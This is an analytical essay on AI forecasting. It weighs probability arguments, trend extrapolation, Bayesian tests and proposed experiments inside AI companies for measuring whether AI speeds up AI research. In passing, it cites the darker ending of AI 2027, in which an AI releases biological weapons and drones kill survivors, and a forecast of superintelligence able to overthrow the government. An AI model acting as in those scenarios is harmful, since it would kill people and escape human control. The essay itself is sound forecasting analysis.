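*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) describes a common reluctance to base beliefs about technology on fragile arguments with many steps. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps can make a forecast look improbable. Suppose a forecast requires AI to automate programming, automate AI research, surpass human experts and transform the economy, all by a certain date. If each step has a 50% chance of happening in time and the steps are independent, the chance of all four is about 6%.

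But the steps are unlikely to be independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all four is now 33%. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities has to use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

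Adding detail to a story also makes it less probable. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors. That exact sequence is very unlikely, as any sequence so specific would be. But a forecast that AI will speed up AI research doesn't depend on those details, so their implausibility is no argument against it.

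Multiplying uncertain terms is a more serious problem for estimates of the feedback loop, whose strength is the product of three terms. If each term could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 3.3. The estimate of 0.56 then becomes a range from 0.17 to 1.9, which includes both a loop that adds little and one that sustains itself.

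### Many curves through the same data

Even good data on today's trend can be consistent with very different futures, as titotal showed with his six curves for the superhuman coder. If time horizons now double every four months, one curve keeps that doubling time constant, while another has each doubling take 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Faster curve's horizon, as a multiple of the steady curve's |
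|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3x |
| 2 years | 6.5x |
| 3 years | 7,400x |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. With a single measurement that imprecise, a forecaster couldn't tell the two curves apart even after two years, just before they would diverge sharply. A series of measurements would make this easier, but anyone choosing between the curves today has to rely on an argument about how AI research works.

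### Who has to explain a change in the trend?

Schubert accepts that the charge of speculation against forecasts such as Cotra's once had merit. He argues that METR's results and AI companies' revenue now show the clear trends that cautious people used to ask for, both in what AI does and in what customers pay for it. Very long timelines would require those trends to slow dramatically, so he puts the burden of proof on people who expect such a slowdown.

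Yarrow Bouchard objects in the comments that a trend is not evidence about the future unless we can explain what causes it. An accelerating car, for example, won't eventually exceed the speed of light. Rising revenue is also consistent with an investment bubble, or with narrow products that are useful and profitable but never lead to AI that can do most work. Bouchard cites Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who think it is misguided to predict AI's future abilities from METR's graph.

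Another commenter, JoshYou, pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in a quarter, a rate of about 80x a year, and was approaching $45 billion in early May. He thought it would be foolish to project that rate to the end of the year, and he was right. By late summer revenue was about $65 billion, a level it would have reached in early June at the spring growth rate. Revenue was still growing very fast, so Schubert's general point still held, but anyone who had extrapolated from the newest and steepest part of the trend would have been badly wrong.

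Bouchard's demand for a cause is reasonable, and forecasters can partly meet it. Spending, chips, algorithms and data explain much of the rise in capability, and each has its own limits. Sceptics who predict that nothing dramatic will happen are also making a forecast, so they need to identify a mechanism that would stop trends now under way. Whitfill and colleagues identify one when they derive later dates from slower growth in compute. An economist who argues that the remaining human tasks will hold back output identifies another.

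Forecasts of little change often lack such an account. Schubert discusses a Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms top humans in research, coding and leadership and handles nearly all physical tasks. They still projected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. Slow adoption might justify that figure, but Schubert suspects many respondents hadn't fully taken in the scenario. Their projection deserves as much scrutiny as a forecast of explosive growth.

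The available trends conflict, so appealing to them can't settle whether to expect business as usual or transformation. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026. If that tripled every year, it would reach $73 trillion in six years, more than half of what the world economy now produces. Long before then, either AI revenue growth has to slow or the economy has to grow faster than its usual few per cent a year. Someone who expects business as usual therefore has to explain the slowdown, just as someone who expects transformation has to explain the acceleration.

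Schubert's argument also gives no special support to an intelligence explosion, because the default it favours is continued fast progress. A forecast that progress will soon become much faster departs from the measured trend, as does a forecast of a slowdown, so the burden he describes falls on both.

### Pinker, Alexander and whether intelligence is one quantity

Pinker objects instead to what the forecasters are extrapolating. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he called most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. His argument most relevant to capability forecasts, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that forecasters wrongly treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through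 observation and experiment.

Alexander answers that his case needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and the expectation that later models will improve again. He also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark (a correlation of about 0.9 between the factor and the score). He compares Pinker's objection to a joke paper which argued that machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

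Alexander has the stronger argument on extrapolation. He quotes Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would improve much, but they improved a lot. Pinker has conceded that he underestimated how capable they would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The general factor is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any two abilities that improve over time will be correlated across generations of models. It also covers only abilities that somebody has tested.

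Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to answer with test scores. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof. This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point because mathematics needs no laboratory.

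Alexander also argues that nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling on AI at any particular level, including just below human ability. That is a good answer to someone who is sure AI will stall, but it also implies that nobody knows the ceiling is far above human level. The argument doesn't show when AI might reach human level.

### Where scepticism stays reasonable

Williams leans towards the sceptics but thinks they should give up several familiar claims. He says a responsible sceptic accepts that capabilities are improving rapidly, doesn't predict with confidence that current methods are about to fail, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Such a sceptic can still argue that self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and economic change more gradual than forecasters expect.

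One of his reasons for doubt is that extraordinary things rarely happen. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the largest transformation in history will happen within a few years. If the reader then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't, the chance rises to about 17%. The low starting point therefore matters, but strong evidence can overcome it.

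Much of the evidence so far does little to distinguish the run-up to an explosion from its most serious rival, steady fast progress. High benchmark scores are strong evidence that AI hasn't stalled, but they are about as likely under either of these views, so they should barely change the odds between them. METR's estimate for Anthropic does favour acceleration, which is why the uncertainty in that estimate matters so much.

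Intuitions about what counts as extraordinary have also been unreliable in this field. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, and it did. He knows of no decisive argument for scepticism, so he thinks sceptics must accept that the people they doubt might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

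### Four checks

A forecast is more than speculation to the extent that it is based on a stated mechanism and measured parameters, has predicted new data, and could be refuted by specified evidence. The table applies these checks to the AI Futures Project's November forecast and to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion.

| Check | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Decades for AI to transform the economy |
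|---|---|---|
| States a mechanism | Yes: AI speeds up AI research | Yes: products, adoption and reorganisation all take time |
| Uses measured parameters | Partly: trends are measured, research taste is mostly judgement | Partly: delays for older technologies, few for AI |
| Has predicted new data | Mixed: good on trends, poor on the latest speed-up | Weakly: rival accounts also expected little effect so far |
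| Says what would refute it | Mostly: the date is close, but with a condition | Partly: rapid transformation would, but there is no near deadline |

The AI Futures Project does best on its mechanism, which it has published in enough detail for critics to find errors. It does worst on new data, because its model had assigned a very low probability to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's assessment three months later. Moving the forecast earlier was a reasonable response, but the new dates haven't yet been tested against later data.

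The 2027 forecast is unusually easy to refute, with two reservations. It assumes that nobody substantially slows development, so the forecasters should say in advance how long a pause would count as a substantial slowdown. They should also say which date the forecast should be judged by. Pinker notes that 2027 was the "modal", or single most likely, year in *AI 2027*, and that the forecasters' medians were somewhat later. The rest of the forecast can therefore still hold if the predicted events don't happen in 2027.

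The slow-diffusion account also has a good mechanism, and it predicts the small rise in finished software despite a large increase in new code. But its main number, the 40 years for electric motors, comes from another technology. Alexander prefers the precedent of personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and he thinks AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. The sceptics therefore also face the reference-class problem, since they have to choose between these precedents. The rapid rise in reported security flaws also shows that some fields can change within months.

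A rapid transformation of the whole economy would refute the slow-diffusion account, but a few more years of slow growth wouldn't confirm it. The account would be easier to test if it included numbers. Alexander, for example, gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. These are guesses, but they let a reader see how much of a disagreement is about AI's abilities and how much is about adoption.

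### Where the charge still applies

The charge of speculation is now weakest against the links from spending to compute and from compute to capability. For these links, forecasters can extend measured trends a year or two ahead and quickly learn if they were wrong. Beyond 2028, the same method depends on companies' spending plans, which can change within a quarter.

The charge applies in part to the claim that AI is speeding up AI research. METR has measured faster progress at one company, but how much of the speedup AI caused is a guess, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind it. The claim that the acceleration will sustain itself is still largely speculative, because plausible values for the strength of the feedback loop fall both above and below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

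The charge of speculation applies most strongly to the step from automated research to a transformed economy. Forecasters have no past case of this step and few measurements of how skill at research carries over to other work. This lack of evidence counts against a forecast of 2030 as much as against a confident forecast that the transformation is decades away.

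## Choosing observations that would settle the disagreement

People who disagree about AI forecasts often take the same news as support for their own view. To avoid this, they can choose an observation in advance and each say how likely they think it is. The observation is a useful test only if their answers differ.

Many obvious candidates fail this requirement. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Narayanan and several of their co-authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So another record score, or another year of small economic effects, does little to show which group is right.

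### How far a result should move a forecast

Suppose a result has a 60% chance of occurring if an intelligence explosion is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The result is then three times as likely in the first case. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update a forecast:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result with an explosion ÷ chance without one)

Someone who gives an explosion a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4. Seeing the result, which has a likelihood ratio of 3, raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The same result moves someone who starts at 50% to 75%. Moving the first person to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, would take a likelihood ratio of 16.

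| What happens | Ratio | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result occurs | 3 | 43% | 75% | 32 |
| The result doesn't occur | 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 22 |
| A much stronger result occurs | 16 | 80% | 94% | 14 |
| Three independent results occur, each with a ratio of 3 | 27 | 87% | 96% | 9 |

In the first row, both people become more confident, but the gap between them grows from 30 points to 32. A good test can therefore make both people more accurate without reducing their disagreement. Several moderate results can shift beliefs as much as one dramatic result if they are independent. Scores on three programming benchmarks wouldn't be independent.

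The two sides also have to agree on the likelihood ratio. A sceptic who thinks an index measures only tasks with checkable answers may expect it to rise quickly whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. For that sceptic the ratio is close to 1, so even a very large rise would barely change their mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good tests through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents look for them together. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes a group that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. One of the best questions would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average, or about one percentage point out of 20.

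The sceptics' low starting point explains part of this. Even a ratio of 16 would raise a forecast of 0.12% only to about 2%. The outcome was also decades away and depended on much that nobody could observe by 2030. Forecasts of automated AI research should be easier to test, because the event is closer and the two sides start from less extreme probabilities.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil expect

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, and disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%, close to the two starting points in the table above.

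Erdil doubts that there will be an explosion driven by software alone, in which a fixed stock of chips yields something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of this within three years.

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. After that, he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, and faster research to quickly remove today's weaknesses, including AI's need for far more data than people require.

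Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Erdil's predictions are specific and easy to check, but they are a poor test of this disagreement. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 should also expect AI to beat video games, as Erdil does. If Kokotajlo gave that a 90% chance and Erdil 80%, success would favour Kokotajlo by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Failure would be stronger evidence, favouring Erdil by a ratio of 2.

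Kokotajlo's forecast of automated research is a better test, but mainly if it comes true. Suppose he gives it a 55% chance of happening in 2027 and a doubter gives it 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 5.5, and a reader who was undecided between them moves to 85% in favour of Kokotajlo's view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5, and the reader moves to 33%. A forecaster who gives an event barely more than even odds loses little credibility if it doesn't happen.

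The same limit applies to Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If it doesn't exist by November 2027, the outcome will be one he gave a two-in-three chance. An undecided reader should then lower their credence in his view only from 50% to 40%, even if the alternative view was that it certainly wouldn't happen.

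The end of 2028 is a better deadline. Cunningham and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by then an AI system could build its own successor without help. Mowshowitz says he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to a superhuman AI researcher by then, assuming no effort to slow down. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a doubter gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and a reader who started at 50% on the forecaster's view should move to 20%.

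But automation by itself wouldn't settle the argument with Erdil, who doubts that an explosion would follow. If AI took over all the research at a leading company and progress continued at its old pace, Kokotajlo would have been right about automation but wrong about the explosion. The most informative observation would therefore be the rate of progress in the first months after automation. That is too late for anyone who wants warning before an explosion, which is the main reason to run experiments now.

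New evidence changed Patel's forecast substantially. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He cites AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and METR's findings at Anthropic. But he hadn't said in advance what would persuade him, so it is hard to tell whether he gave this evidence the right weight.

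### Experiments inside AI companies

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments could settle much of the dispute about a software explosion. The simplest experiment would test for a compute bottleneck by giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measuring each team's progress.

The size of the difference between teams matters. The table shows how much research effort rises when only labour increases, assuming labour and compute start equally important. The elasticities in the first and last rows roughly match Whitfill and Wu's two contradictory estimates.

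| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the labour | Research effort with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.25 | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1 | 1.4x | 3.2x |
| 2.58 | 1.5x | 4.6x |

Doubling the labour barely separates the last two rows, and with a few teams of uneven ability, noise could easily hide even the difference between 1.2x and 1.5x. A tenfold increase would make the differences much clearer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to save money, and doing so would also make a tenfold increase practical, since no company will hire ten times as many people for an experiment. But the agents may all have the same weaknesses, so a poor result could reflect their lack of judgement as well as a shortage of compute.

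Another experiment would repeat past research under a cap on compute. A company could choose an important training method discovered in, say, 2025, and give the problem it solved to agents whose training data ends before the discovery. The agents could run only small experiments, and the company would then test their best ideas in one large run. If the agents found methods as good as the original, small experiments would be enough for at least some important discoveries. If their ideas worked only at small scale, Erdil's doubt about progress on a fixed stock of chips would look much stronger. The company would have to repeat this with many methods, including some that failed, because a single success could be luck.

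A third experiment would measure how much a better model helps research. Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials of this, because surveys of today's users don't measure the benefit of each extra point of capability. Suppose a company gives some teams a model that scores five ECI points higher than the other teams' model. On Cunningham and colleagues' central assumptions, the feedback loop sustains itself if each point adds 15% to research effort, so the teams with the better model would need to achieve about twice as much as the others. Their rough estimate of 9% per point implies only 1.5 times as much, and a figure of 3%, which allows for researchers' dependence on compute, implies 1.2 times.

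METR's trial with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar design, but it covered a single eight-hour task. The new trial would have to run for months and score the research itself, not the amount of code. It would also have to give both groups the same compute for experiments. Otherwise the company might give more chips to the teams with the better model, and nobody could tell whether the chips or the model had helped.

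Patel's argument depends on AI research having checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers and had the original authors judge the results. Repeating the test with fifty papers could show whether Patel is right. If AI research is as checkable as he thinks, the share of the agents' papers that the judges accept should rise quickly with successive models. If it isn't, the agents' engineering should improve, but the judges should still reject most of their conclusions.

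### What to ask companies for

Companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues give a long list and consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide research spending among inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to technical advances.

The table connects the main items to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, where u is the rise in research effort from more capable AI and v is the rise in capability from better algorithms.

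| What a company could publish | What it would help to estimate | Problem with current figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and so the return to research | Outsiders' estimates for recent models are uncertain |
| Efficiency gains in training runs of several sizes | v | Estimates assume that algorithms help equally at every scale |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in human research effort | Public headcounts include all staff |
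| Spending on experimental compute, by area and year | Growth in research effort, and whether experiments are a bottleneck | Known figures give its share of compute, not of all research spending |
| Spending on running AI researchers | u, and growth in research effort | There are almost none |
| Total research spending and an index of input prices | Growth in research effort, by a separate method | Chip prices fall while wages don't, so no standard index fits |
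| Results of AI, people and mixed teams on real training problems, with costs | u, measured directly | Benchmark questions differ from real training problems |
| Compute used in post-training | How capability depends on compute | Companies publish little about post-training |
| How the cost of raising money changes as models improve | The loop from capability to funding | Revenue figures leave out investors' expectations, which finance most spending |

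Knowing what share of research spending goes to AI agents could change the estimated return to research. The economists' estimate of 1 assumes that research effort grows 3x a year. It leaves out a 100-fold rise over six months in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents, because nobody outside the company knows how much of total research spending those agents account for. The economists measure growth in research effort as an average across inputs, weighted by spending. If agents accounted for 5% of spending and grew 100-fold in six months while everything else grew 3x a year, total research effort would have grown at an annual rate of about 4.5x. With efficiency still growing 3x a year, the return to research would be about 0.7, and the threshold for u would rise from about 15% per ECI point to 21%.

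A company could mislead readers about the feedback loop if it published only its spending on agents, which would make an explosion look less likely, or only its efficiency growth, which would make one look more likely.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published one relevant series of figures in November 2026, showing how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI measures it before post-training, so extra training on benchmark-style problems at that later stage can't improve the figures.

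Readers would need each model's training compute to separate better algorithms from larger training runs, and so to use the series to measure how fast pretraining efficiency is growing. Even then, the series wouldn't show an acceleration that came entirely from post-training, so it is a useful check on only one part of the loop, and the rest of the list is still needed.

### Getting evidence out of companies

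Companies keep the best evidence secret, and they have some good reasons to. Anthropic worries about helping competitors go faster, a concern McCandlish repeated in the post that ETV Bharat reproduced. That is a reasonable argument against publishing a training method. It is a much weaker argument against publishing the share of research spending that goes to agents, because a competitor would learn little from that figure about how to build a better model.

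Outside evaluators can examine material that a company won't publish. Anthropic has promised to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of them, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. But access doesn't guarantee that the evaluators' published findings will be informative, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed.

A company and its evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing on the questions and the form of the published answers before anyone analyses the data. For example, they might agree to publish whether u is below 5%, between 5% and 15%, or above 15% per ECI point. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluators, but the company could no longer withhold a result because it was embarrassing.

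### Results that would count against each side

The strongest evidence against forecasts of an intelligence explosion, such as Kokotajlo's, would be AI taking over nearly all the research at a leading company without progress accelerating further. A rising share of automated work combined with a steady pace of improvement would be an early sign. A missed date would be weaker evidence, especially if companies deliberately slow down, because these forecasts assume that they don't.

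Those who doubt a software explosion but expect fast progress to continue, such as Erdil, should change their minds if a company's models improve faster and faster while its stock of chips stays fixed. An agreement to limit chip purchases could accidentally hold that stock fixed. Forecasts that assume no slowdown could then no longer be tested, but the agreement would provide the best available test of the software loop, as long as researchers remained free to work on algorithms.

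The hardest test of the slow-diffusion account is outside software. Security researchers adopted AI within months, but they could check its results and already worked on computers. Similar changes in hospitals, construction or local government within two or three years would be strong evidence that organisations can adapt much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, while more code or benchmark records would not be.

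The dates below are the earliest at which each result could reasonably be available. The dates for experiments assume that a company agrees to run them in early 2027.

| Observation | Date | Expected by forecasters of an explosion | Expected by doubters | Link it tests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR repeats its Anthropic study with the same method | November 2027 | Pace well above 2x its old level | Pace near 2x or lower | AI's effect on AI research | The index favours checkable tasks, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow |
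| Best public ECI score | End of 2027 | Clearly more than 14 points a year | About 14 points a year | Effective compute to capability | Companies may hold back their best models |
| Ten times the AI labour, same compute | Mid-2027 | At least 3x the research | Little more than 1.3x | Whether compute is a bottleneck | Ideas that work in small experiments may fail in large runs |
| Teams using models five ECI points apart | End of 2027 | About 2x the research or more | 1.5x or less | Strength of the feedback loop | Managers may choose projects that suit AI |
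| Agents answer questions from 50 unpublished papers | End of 2027 | Researchers accept a fast-growing share | Good engineering, but mostly rejections | AI's ability to do research alone | Judges may be too harsh on rivals to their own work |
| AI does all research at a leading company | End of 2028 | Probably yes | Probably no | Automation of AI research | People may keep formal control, or a pause may delay it |
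| Progress in the year after full automation | 2028 or later | Many years' progress in one | Roughly the earlier pace | Whether acceleration sustains itself | The company may buy many more chips at the same time |
| Compute growth slows | 2029 or later | Capability keeps accelerating | Capability slows roughly in proportion | Dependence of algorithms on compute | Scarcity may lead researchers to more efficient methods |
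| Releases and use of new software | End of 2027 | Both start to catch up with the growth in code | Both stay far behind | Capability to economic output | Public data leave out software that companies build for themselves |
| National productivity after AI can do most office work | About three years afterwards | Growth far above 3% a year | Growth below 3% a year | Capability to economic output | Investment in data centres can raise output before AI replaces much work |
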